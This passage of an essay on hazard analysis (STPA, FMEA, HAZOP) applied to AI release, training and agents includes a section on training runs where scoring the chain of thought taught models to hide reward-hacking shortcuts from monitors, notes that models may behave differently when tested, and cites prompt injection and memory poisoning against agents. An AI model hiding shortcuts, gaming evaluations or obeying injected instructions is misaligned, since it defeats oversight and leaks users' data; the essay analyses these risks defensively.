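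The analyst then asks four questions about every command. Could it be unsafe not to give it? Could it be unsafe to give it? Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? Could it stop too soon or go on too long? The table applies these questions to the release manager, where continued monitoring is the action that could stop too soon.

| Type of unsafe action | What the release manager does | What follows |
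|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Withholds approval from a version that corrects missed threats | The old version goes on missing them |
| Given when unsafe | Approves a version that misses veiled threats | The company leaves veiled threats online |
| Wrong time or order | Approves the corrected version three weeks after the first complaints | Users face three more weeks of missed threats |
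| Stopped too soon | Ends close monitoring after two days | A fault that appears only at weekends goes unnoticed |

A company that sees approval purely as a safeguard will probably consider only the second row. Withholding an urgent correction can be just as harmful, and adding more approvers makes delay more likely.

In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. The manager might make a bad decision despite having good information. In one of Yamaguchi and Thomas's scenarios, a radiotherapy operator starts treatment on the wrong patient, believing somebody else has already verified the patient's identity. A release manager could likewise believe the safety team has tested for veiled threats, while the safety team assumes the manager will ask if a test is needed.

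The information might also be misleading. If the evaluation report gives only an overall accuracy of 99.5 percent, or describes an earlier version of the model, approval may be reasonable given what the manager has seen.

A correct decision can also fail to take effect. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) works through a Google engineer's decision to return a faulty service to its previous version. The engineer might lack permission and not find out, because the release system reports the problem only on a screen the engineer doesn't check. Or the command might arrive, but the old version might not start because somebody has since switched off another service it needs.

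The company might therefore need to make one named person responsible for the test, add a separate score for threats to the report, or practise returning to the old version before it releases the new one. A second approver who reads the same report would solve none of these problems. In an FMEA, the analyst might simply have listed the manager's approval as a current control and given it a detectability score. With STPA, the analyst can examine the human check itself, including what the person sees and believes.

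*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a 2024 article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss for the computing association USENIX, describes a 2021 outage at Google. The outage involved a program that lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that a person could intervene, but it notified nobody that the change was pending. The reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

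Holthaus, apparently describing the same case, says the delay was 30 days and that no engineer was watching the indicators of the coming change. On a hazard analysis worksheet, a month for someone to intervene would have looked like a generous safeguard.

### What each method finds on the same system

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher used STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, then used FMEA and found 21. The two analyses took about the same time.

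They report that 13 hazards were common to both lists, 9 appeared only in the STPA and 8 only in the FMEA, but their detailed comparison shows 11 STPA hazards with no match in the FMEA. The counts differ because 13 FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. Counting each hazard once gives 30, with 11 in both analyses, 11 only in the STPA and 8 only in the FMEA. From these counts, the capture-recapture formula estimates a true total of about 38 (22 × 19 / 11), so about eight hazards may be missing from both analyses.

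The hazards found only with STPA included unnecessary automatic braking. Those found only with FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest RPNs in the study. STPA therefore missed a failure in the mechanism that lets the driver take over, which suggests that it cannot be relied on to find every weakness in human control. Neither analyst found any hazard that the researchers classed as human error, but the researchers note that the system involves little human input.

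STPA produced more detailed causes, such as delayed or corrupted signals. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this mainly to its prompts, such as "provided" and "not provided". If they are right, HAZOP might share some of the advantage, since its guide words serve much the same purpose. But only one analyst used each method, so the difference could also come from the analysts.

Yamaguchi and Thomas compared their own STPA of a radiotherapy machine with an FMEA that another team had published. The FMEA listed 104 failure modes by one of their counts and 74 by another. Their STPA produced 99 unsafe control actions, but they reported only ten causal scenarios in total. Each of these numbers measures something different.

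Treating the wrong patient is a more useful comparison. The FMEA team gave the cause as "lack of attention" and assigned the failure an RPN of 84, below the team's limit of 125 for acceptable risk. Yamaguchi and Thomas found five scenarios. An intercom could connect the operator to the wrong room, a patient might not hear or understand the question, staff might forget to mention a schedule change, the operator might assume that a colleague had verified the patient, or the intercom could break. The obvious response to "lack of attention" is to tell operators to be more careful, but these scenarios give designers a reason to add checks, such as a wristband scan that must match the treatment file before the machine will start.

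Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this test was not neutral. Sulaman and colleagues observe that the people who developed STPA, or helped to, also carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one of these, the analysts found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official documents. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari also reported that STPA had revealed faults in some systems that users of traditional methods had ignored. There is less independent evidence, and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA gave similar results and complemented each other.

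### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020 and has since applied it to many of its internal systems. *STPA for Software Workshop*, by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, reports that Barroso alone has worked on dozens over five years, using STPA and a related method for investigating accidents. According to the USENIX article, each analysis takes engineer-weeks, and together they have revealed hundreds of scenarios that could have caused harm.

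Klein and colleagues give the clearest example. Google was designing a program to add road closures to Google Maps. The program would compare a supplier's latest list of closures with the previous one and send any differences to the map. If the message about a new closure on 25th Street for a parade did not get through, the street would stay open on the map and drivers could end up in the parade. The next list would also include the closure, so the program would find no difference and would not resend the message.

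In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says the design had seemed simple, but a 90-minute session with its developers revealed about three gaps. The full analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that correcting the faults after release would have taken months. They describe it as a case where "no component failed". That description slightly favours STPA, since the problem begins when a message fails to reach the map. An FMEA analyst who asked what would happen next might also have found it.

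Google uses STPA but does not sell it, so its account is more credible than a consultancy's. But Google has not published a count of the outages STPA prevented, or tested STPA against an ordinary design review of the same length. Google is also frank about the difficulties. Holthaus reports that teaching people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop was very hard. Only about half the people who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyze their own systems.

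### In defence of the older methods

These difficulties support an objection that one engineer raised on a system-safety mailing list in 2014. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (ARP 4761 is a guideline for assessing aircraft safety), the engineer agrees that traditional FMEA does not find all hazards, but argues that people could do much better by improving the methods they know than by learning a new model of how organisations and machines interact. The obvious improvement would be a reliable way to check whether an analysis is complete, which FMEA lacks.

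This reply is sensible for a company whose staff already use FMEA well. A team could add STPA's four questions to an FMEA of its approval steps in an afternoon, without learning the rest of the method. The team would still have no way to test whether its analysis is complete, but STPA users have the same problem, because the four questions cover every command in the diagram but the diagram may omit a controller.

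Sulaman and colleagues add that FMEA produces a ranking, however flawed, while STPA has no step for scoring severity or setting priorities. A company using STPA to decide where a human check is worth most must therefore estimate frequencies and losses separately. Google does not try to estimate probabilities for this purpose, because they are hard to get right without many past cases. Klein says the Maps engineers rank scenarios by the number of ways they can arise and the cost of preventing them. This is practical for choosing software fixes, but it can rank a cheap fix for a trivial loss above an expensive fix for a serious one.

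### When the system changes after the analysis

Chemical companies use a procedure called management of change to keep their analyses up to date. Before modifying a process, a company records the technical reason, considers the effect on safety, revises its operating instructions and decides who must authorise the work. The reviewers can then ask for a new hazard analysis of the parts affected. OSHA's safety standard requires such a procedure for every change except a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the same specification as the old one. Williams completed its management of change review only after its new valves were in use.

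An AI developer could easily mistake a new version of a model for a replacement in kind, since it accepts the same inputs and returns the same type of output. Ariane 5's designers had a similar reason to trust a program that had flown on Ariane 4. A new version can also change how useful a human check is, even if the rest of the pipeline stays the same. If an agent's summaries become more fluent and persuasive, a reviewer may catch fewer of the remaining errors, and the check may work better elsewhere in the pipeline.

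Some changes happen without a decision that anyone could review. People who post threats invent new slang, so an unchanged model gradually misses more threats. This is called drift, and a company can detect it only by continuing to measure the model's performance. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently than they do in use, so even a recent evaluation could mislead the person who approves a release.

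Frequent re-analysis takes a lot of time. If a company repeated Google's 26-hour study every week, it would spend 1,352 hours a year on one small program, about three quarters of an engineer's working year. It could save time by analysing only the control loops that have changed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also recommends starting with the most important losses, and cites a 2021 Google pilot study as evidence that modest effort can produce useful results early.

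### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Language models could make re-analysis much faster, since they can draft a worksheet in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects measurements of how good such drafts are. In one study, 64 percent of a model's responses contained useful information. In another, only 19 to 37 percent of the HAZOP scenarios from four leading models were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 had listed for an STPA.

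The last of these results comes from a model several generations old, and newer models probably do better. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool and had language models use it to analyze the tool's own design. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and all 8 principles for governing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3, respectively. The scoring program counted a principle as recovered if certain wording appeared in the output, so these results show that better models write more complete analyses, but they do not measure how many real hazards the models find.

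The tool's software also guards against omissions by creating a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and unsafe-action type. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But a model lists the controllers without a similar constraint. If it leaves out the release manager, the software creates no entries for that role, and the finished table will still look complete.

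Somebody also has to check the draft. Tetteh and colleagues obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At five minutes each, an engineer would need about four to fifteen hours to read them, which is less than Google's 26 hours but still a lot for a weekly task. Reading the draft is also a human check, and readers usually notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one.

Siddique argues that a model's draft can make the engineer's thinking worse. Engineers may adopt the model's categories, spend most of their time verifying its entries, and doubt any hazard it did not list, while managers shorten the schedule because the first draft took only minutes. Siddique assumes that these four effects multiply, so if each left an engineer with 80 percent of their remaining ability to find new hazards, only 41 percent would be left.

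Siddique did not test this theory on hazard analysts. The closest evidence in the paper is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. Models' abilities have changed a good deal since then, but relying on a draft with gaps is still risky.

The order of work can reduce that risk. Siddique suggests that engineers make their own list before they see the model's, or that engineers and model work separately and a lead analyst combines the results. Separate lists also allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many entries both missed, though a model that learned from engineers' worksheets may miss the same ones they do. After an update, the model could redo its analysis and show the engineers only what had changed, so they would not have to reread all 183 entries.

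## Hazard analyses of model development

Somebody has to divide the work into steps before an engineer or a language model can fill in a worksheet. In a chemical plant, the steps largely follow from the drawings, but model development has no standard drawing. Four published analyses divide it in different ways and therefore propose different checks. None reports how many errors a person making those checks would catch.

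### From an underwater vehicle back to its labels

Qi and colleagues tried their three-level HAZOP on an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock by itself. A model recognizes and locates objects in the camera images, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path. The published analysis covers this perception system but not the part that plans the vehicle's movements.

It has eleven nodes. Three belong to the whole system: the user, the hardware and data transmission. Six belong to development, including data collection, labelling, preprocessing, deployment and the choice of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training). The last two, feature extraction and object detection, are inside the model.

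At the system level, the guide word NO covers a camera that sends no data, which could leave the vehicle drifting in a current. The remedies include a second, acoustic guidance system and a rule that the vehicle keeps a safe distance when it is uncertain. A mistake in development can't hurt anyone until it affects the model and then the vehicle, so Qi and colleagues call it a "latent hazard". They also add guide words for the development level, such as WRONG, PERTURBED for deliberate tampering, and INCAPABLE for data that nobody can label. The table paraphrases three of their rows.

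| Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | WRONG label | Low accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Sanity check of the labels; keep accuracy on critical objects above X |
| Labelling | INCAPABLE label | Low accuracy | The data are incomplete | The same two remedies |
| Data collection | Attack | Poisoned training data | Somebody has contaminated the data | A detector that uses records of where the data came from |

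The rows point to a plausible place for a human check, but they don't define the check. Qi and colleagues give no value for X and don't specify who performs the sanity check or how many labels to examine. The two labelling rows also need different remedies. A second labeller can correct a wrong label, but if an image is too murky to show the dock, somebody has to collect a better image.

Qi and colleagues suggest that, after considering severity, analysts prioritize hazards that appear at several nodes, because these may occur more often. The number of nodes is a weak guide to frequency, since an analyst who splits one node into three can make the same hazard appear three times. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes, threats and remedies across the levels, which could supply the frequencies needed to judge how useful a check would be. But the probabilities in their example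 are illustrative, and experts would have to estimate the real ones.

To save work, a team may skip the lowest level once remedies at the higher levels deal with every hazard. Qi and colleagues justify this by assuming that higher-level remedies are easier. A remedy on the vehicle works against many causes at once, but keeping a safe distance "if uncertain" helps only when the model's uncertainty is a good sign of error. If labellers have consistently marked a certain kind of rock as a dock, the model may be confident and wrong, so the labels still need checking.

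### A template for eleven steps

Carmakers use process FMEA, a version of FMEA that analyzes the steps of making a product instead of the product's parts. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies it to model development. Most of them work for the self-driving company Torc, and Seifert works for the certification company TÜV Rheinland.

Their pipeline starts earlier than most, with the request for data. The later steps are collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing the data, then training, tuning, analyzing, deploying and validating the model, and finally analyzing feedback from its use. Starting with the request helps in placing checks, because if developers ask for the wrong data, or ask so late that the season has changed, the model will be unprepared for winter roads even if every later step goes perfectly. The proposed remedies are to define the problem clearly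 and to have experts in the field review the request, which adds a human check before any data are collected.

The template comes with the steps, failure modes, causes and recommended practices filled in. For example, the guide word "missing" at the preprocessing step points to poor handling of missing values, and the recommended practice is a standard procedure for cleaning data. The team adds the usual scores and names an owner for each action.

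Some of the template's remedies don't match the failures they are listed for. For incorrectly scaled data, the template recommends automating the creation of new input features, and for poor features, documenting every transformation. Documentation helps somebody trace a mistake later, but it doesn't prevent it. A team that assumed each listed practice controls its failure would give detectability scores that are too low.

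Schmitt and colleagues favour automation over human checks in much of the pipeline, because people make mistakes when they handle data. Automation is reasonable for checking that every record has the right format. But a program with a wrong rule applies it to every record, so somebody should look at a sample of its output at least once. The order of the steps also needs care, because the list puts validation on unseen data after deployment, although the deployment step does require the model to meet performance thresholds first.

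The main contribution is the list, which gives a team with no experience of hazard analysis somewhere to start, though it has the blind spots of any template. Schmitt and colleagues say the method can identify the steps that affect risk most, but they left a demonstration to future work. They published no scores from a real project, so the paper doesn't show which step would rank first.

### Teams as part of the pipeline

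An FMEA of training data might miss a lack of communication between the people who collected the data and the people who train the model. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA, which uses diagrams of commands and feedback, to include such gaps. They applied it to a linear formula that warns doctors in the Netherlands of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

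The lead author carried out the analyses. The sepsis analysis drew on one meeting with a developer and a published paper. The insulin study involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, and the image study involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, so the analyses probably differ in depth. Each analysis included three diagrams, which mostly covered separate stages such as data work, model development and use.

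Rismani and colleagues kept STPA's four steps but interpreted them differently. They counted harms such as loss of privacy and creativity alongside injury. They also let a component's role depend on how people use it. The sepsis alert advises doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert in effect controls them. The diagram then shows a doctor's approval as a human check, even though the doctor has no power to stop anything.

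The most common organisational problem was missing feedback between teams. Developers of image generators often use datasets that another group collected at another time, so they have no way to tell that group about a fault. In one diagram, an analyst responsible for AI ethics and safety sends requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists, but the analyst receives no feedback about the finished dataset. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need to formally approve data quality.

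That is the clearest human check in the four analyses, since it has a place, a reason and a likely person to carry it out. But according to the same study, it could fail if the analyst doesn't have time to review the dataset before a launch. Approval under those conditions would do little to detect problems.

Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and tested the written guideline with graduate students. They did not compare their results with a second independent analysis or with later incidents. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, and recommend that several analysts analyze the same system and compare their lists.

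### What a reviewer would see

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) presents an FMEA of AI systems that lists twelve failure modes with their causes, the signals that would reveal them, and possible controls. It sorts the failures into four levels, from a technical component up to networks of agents and their governance. The column of signals is useful to a reviewer, who needs to know what a failure looks like as well as where it begins.

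New users or new sensors, for example, can cause drift. One sign of drift is an increase in errors on "sentinel" cases, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The control is to re-evaluate the affected area and route uncertain cases more cautiously. A company could turn this into a human check by having a specialist read the sentinel cases that the new version gets wrong.

Most of the table concerns systems in use, so it is more useful for monitoring than for checking labels or a training run. It has no scores, so it doesn't rank the failures. Pan and colleagues do name the measurements needed to evaluate a check: how often it misses serious failures, how often it interrupts sound work, how long it takes to notice a problem, and how much of reviewers' time it uses. A company could combine these figures with losses to calculate the value of a check from its own records. Pan and colleagues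 say that such records are still mostly missing, and that several of the controls they recommend for agents are good practice but their effect in the field has not yet been measured.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A real training error is a better test of these methods than an invented one. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to look for these shortcuts.

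*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

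The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, the use of these words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused their decline.

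A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26 percent increase means that 100 shortcuts became 126, the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. By the end, even a reviewer who caught every mention could have found at most 64 percent of the shortcuts.

In a HAZOP, the natural node is the scoring of each attempt, and the intent is that the scorer judges the solution without seeing the reasoning. The guide word AS WELL AS gives the deviation in which the scorer also receives the reasoning. The cause might be a setting that passes on the whole transcript, and the consequence is that training discourages the model from mentioning shortcuts.

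The published analyses nearly cover this case. Qi and colleagues include no node for scoring, and their nearest entry is a WRONG hyperparameter setting. Schmitt and colleagues include a training step, but the failures they list for it are a badly fitted model, the wrong algorithm and poor settings, and the monitoring they recommend tracks measures such as loss and accuracy. Those measures could stay good while the reasoning becomes less informative. Their warning against relying on a single metric is more helpful because a team that tracked the solutions and the reasoning separately would have seen the two diverge. Pan and colleagues list a mismatch between a system's plan and its actions as a signal of unsound reasoning, and a reviewer would have needed to look for that mismatch.

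An STPA diagram might have made the danger easier to understand. It would show the penalty as a command to the model and the model's written reasoning as part of the developers' feedback. An analyst would then see that penalizing the reasoning changes the information developers use to judge whether the penalty works.

Choosing the right node and guide word is easy once Google has published the answer. A team without that knowledge might consider five quantities at each of eleven steps and combine each quantity with seven guide words, which gives 385 deviations. Discussing each for five minutes would take about 32 hours, and the team would have no special reason to single out this deviation.

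However, OpenAI knew about the hazard. It had already shown that scoring a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour, and it had a policy against such scoring. Yet OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, was accidentally scored during training. A new automated system found the error afterwards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to scoring and also affected two other models. The error went unnoticed for a long time, and an earlier one had already exposed some of the reasoning of Opus 4.6, one of those two models.

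These cases resemble the Williams explosion, where the company knew about the hazard but nobody inspected the locks. OpenAI needed a person or system to confirm that each run followed its policy. Another worksheet entry reading "do not score the reasoning" would have added nothing to that policy.

Before a run, an engineer could read the exact text that the scorer receives. Reading one transcript would catch a setting that affects all of them, but would probably miss an error like Anthropic's. If 8 percent of transcripts are affected at random, the engineer has to read 36 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected transcript. A program can do this better. It can give the scorer pairs of transcripts with the same solution but different reasoning, and report any pair with different scores. If the scorer is itself a language model, its scores may vary a little by chance, so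 the program has to repeat the comparison. The engineer then has to make sure that the test covers every scorer and that somebody acts on its results.

An FMEA team would still have trouble scoring the severity of this failure. The share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled in Google's run, but OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning will eventually do damage. The severity therefore probably depends on how much of the training the error affects, which a single score from 1 to 10 does not show.

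### Retraining, rollback and urgent fixes

Many hazard analyses of chemical plants leave out non-routine work, and the analyses of model development have a similar gap. Qi and colleagues' eleven nodes include neither retraining nor rollback. Schmitt and colleagues mention both, but mainly as remedies, with regular retraining to keep a model from becoming obsolete and rollback to return the company to a release with known limitations. They also recommend against letting a model learn while in use, because it could then change without being tested.

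A remedy such as retraining can itself go wrong. Rismani and colleagues list it among the changes that can outpace a company's safeguards. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair, so the company has to record the new version, retest the parts it affects and compare failure rates before and after. They show how to make such a comparison with records of self-driving cars in California, using the number of times a car left autonomous mode per mile driven. A company that ignored mileage could mistake a month with less driving for a successful repair. From December 2017 to November 2019, Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month, while Waymo's fell by about 2 percent a month, which was too little to distinguish from no change.

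None of the four analyses works through a rollback step by step, as a good HAZOP of a plant start-up would. The table attempts this as an illustration.

| Step | Deviation | What could follow | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a version to restore | OTHER THAN a sound version | The old version has the same fault | An engineer tests it on the cases that exposed the fault |
| Restore the version | PART OF the release | The old model runs with the new version's filters | A second engineer compares each component with the old release record |
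| Return to normal work | NO correction of the cause | The next retraining brings the fault back | Somebody inspects the corrected training setup before closing the incident |

The first row describes a realistic danger. OpenAI's scoring error affected its Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, so rolling back from GPT-5.4 Instant to the model before it would not have removed the error. A team that assumes the previous version is safe is relying on a check that may never have happened.

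Hazard analyses of model development give urgent fixes the least attention. The closest entry, in Rismani and colleagues' study, is developers having too little time before a deadline to meet the safety requirements. A sudden halt raises similar questions. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training data were teaching its models. Before restarting the training, a company has to decide who confirms that the data have changed and which models have already learned from the old data. Companies would do better to settle this before a halt, when nobody is in a hurry.

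### Checking early or late

As on the production line, an early correction can take much less work than a late one. If an engineer finds before training begins that the scorer receives the reasoning, the correction might be one changed setting. If the engineer finds this after the run, other teams may already have built on the model or used its answers as training data.

But an early check works only for errors that somebody has thought to look for, while a late check can reveal an effect whose cause nobody listed on a worksheet. Effects also become easier to see as training goes on. Suppose the share of unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run rose steadily from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and a reviewer wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. The reviewer would compare equally large samples of shortcuts from the start of training and from a later point.

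| Time of the later sample | Share unmentioned | Shortcuts needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| After a tenth of the run | 13.7% | About 2,700 |
| Halfway | 23.8% | About 140 |
| At the end | 36.4% | About 40 |

If one solution in twenty contains a shortcut, a reviewer must still examine about 800 solutions from each point to collect the smallest of these samples, unless software picks out the solutions likely to contain one. For a long run, reviewing halfway through may be a sensible compromise, since the reviewer needs about three and a half times as many examples as at the end but can save half the cost of a wasted run.

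Late review is harder when the error destroys the evidence. As the penalty takes effect, a reviewer who reads the reasoning to look for shortcuts gets worse at finding them, however long the run. The late reviewer therefore has to look for shortcuts in the solutions first, then check whether the reasoning mentions them. The early check also has to continue after the first day. Anthropic's earlier scoring error was concentrated near the end of training, so an engineer who inspected the scorer's input only before the run could easily have missed it.

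## Hazard analyses of AI agents

An agent's tool calls are easier to check than a training run, because each call is a separate action that software can hold until a rule or a person lets it through. The hard part is deciding which calls to hold. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to decide this for a small agent that manages a calendar.

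### A leaked medical appointment

The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list calendar events, change an event and send an email. In the example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The agent points out that this conflicts with a work meeting with Bob and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change, revealing the appointment in the email.

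Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked. There was a human check, but the user approved only the new meeting time, and the harm came from an email the agent wrote afterwards.

Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects, directly the user and indirectly the others at the meeting, and turn what each group values into losses to consider. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Another is a delay in hearing about a change, since the other attendees value timely news. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. The first requirement here is that emails about an event contain only essential details, such as its time and place, and no private reasons unless the user authorizes them. The second is that the agent promptly tell everyone else attending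 whenever it changes an event.

A language model could misjudge either requirement, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that software can enforce. Under the first rule, the details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that must be kept private from its recipient. Under the second, one email to every attendee must directly follow each change.

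This is a loose version of STPA that omits the diagram of controllers and the four questions about each command. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move an important meeting by mistake, but neither rule prevents this. An analyst who asked whether a calendar change could ever be unsafe would have had to address that mistake.

### Four tiers

Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's possible actions into four tiers.

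| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Refuses the action | An email containing information that is private to its recipient |
| Required | Makes sure the action happens | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowed | Lets the action through without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmed | Waits for the user's decision | An email with private information that the user may want to share |

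Only the last tier involves a person. Separate software would enforce all four tiers so that the agent could not ignore them. The aim is to ask users only when their decision could lead to a real loss, partly because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

For many hazards, a fixed rule is better than a human check. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 notices a month and the user spends ten seconds approving each one. That takes almost three hours, and if the user spots nine leaks in ten, the tenth still gets out. A rule that strips out the details takes none of the user's time and works as well on the last email as on the first. The user is needed when the right answer depends on something the software can't know, such as whether Bob has already heard about the illness. If 20 of the 1,000 emails raise a question like that, the user can answer them all in about three minutes. (These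 figures are invented.)

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block every email the agent tries to send after listing the calendar's events. But if the agent has to list the events to find a conflict, this would also block the notices that the second rule requires. They also suggest using an email template approved in advance, which avoids the problem. An email that says "The meeting has moved to 3 p.m." satisfies both rules without anyone having to confirm it.

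### What the formal model checked

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. They described the agent's tools, its messages and the privacy labels on its data, and Alloy's analyzer searched every possible sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for one that violated a rule. Without the rules, the analyzer quickly found sequences in which the agent sent out private data in an email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

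Within its limit, such a search is more thorough than trying out sample conversations, but it shows only that the rules work if the labels are right. If the calendar labels "Clinic, noon" as public, the software will let the entry through. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to supply labels for what it can do, whether its data are confidential and how far to trust its output. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has only optional hints. A tool could also label data "unsure", which would trigger a request for confirmation. Many such labels in a calendar could bring back the frequent requests that the tiers were meant to prevent.

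The model contained no deployed agent and no users. Doshi and colleagues plan to build the software that intercepts tool calls, and then to measure how many risky interactions their process covers and how much the confirmation requests tire users. Until then, nobody knows how often users would make the right decision when they see a request.

### A HAZOP of one email

A HAZOP team could examine the same agent one tool call at a time. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among strategies for systems built on language models, but no HAZOP of an agent's tool calls seems to have been published. The table gives an illustrative example. The node is the call that sends an email, and the intent is to tell each attendee the new time once, after the meeting has moved, without revealing anything private.

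| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO email | The email tool times out, and the agent treats the task as finished | Bob turns up at noon | Required: software counts one notice per attendee |
| AS WELL AS the time, the reason for the move | The agent has read the whole calendar | Colleagues learn of the appointment | Blocked |
| AS WELL AS the time, a note that may be private | The user typed "job interview overran" in the event | Bob learns something the user may have wanted to hide | Confirmed |
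| OTHER THAN the right recipient | The address book contains two Bobs | The wrong Bob gets the notice | Blocked unless the address is on the guest list |
| EARLY email | The agent writes before the calendar change has gone through | Bob plans for a time that may never be booked | Blocked until the change succeeds |
| REVERSE: a recipient directs the agent | An outsider's invitation contains an instruction to forward the calendar | The user's schedule goes to the outsider | Blocked by the privacy rule |

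Only one of the six rows needs a person. EARLY also reveals a gap in Doshi and colleagues' second rule, which requires an email after every change but doesn't forbid one before it.

The analysis must also cover the calendar change, because the agent could move the wrong meeting and still send an accurate, punctual email about it. Asking the user "Move it to 3 PM?" failed to prevent the leak, but it is a good human check here, since relying on the user's knowledge of which meeting matters more is better than relying on any rule.

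### Agents with more tools

Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do almost anything. The work also grows quickly with the number of tools. Three tools can follow one another in nine ordered pairs, counting repeats, so a team that spends five minutes on each pair needs 45 minutes. Fifty tools make 2,500 pairs, which would take more than 200 hours. Some harms also require three steps rather than two.

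An agent does not have the fixed sequence of steps that, according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), designers usually give an ordinary business process. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes applications in which agents may also change the application's structure while it runs. That structure includes the points where a person must approve something, so a change could remove a check that an analyst had placed. The paper proposes that developers declare in advance what the application may do and how its structure may change, and that separate software enforce those limits. An analyst could then study the tools and the limits instead of trying to predict every sequence of steps an agent might take.

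### Ready-made lists of agent failures

A team can also start from a list of known failures. In April 2025, Microsoft security testers Bryan, Severi and colleagues published one, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which they call a "failure mode and effects analysis". They tested agents, reviewed designs and interviewed outside developers, and listed 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17 also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Each entry describes the failure's likely effects and where it tends to occur, which helps a team decide where to place a check. The team would still have to estimate how often each failure would occur in its own agent and how large the losses would be.

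One of the 27 failure modes is memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an agent to store a false or malicious note that it acts on later. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) suggests requiring outside validation of every memory update. Few people would think to put a check there, because saving a note looks harmless and is easy to undo.

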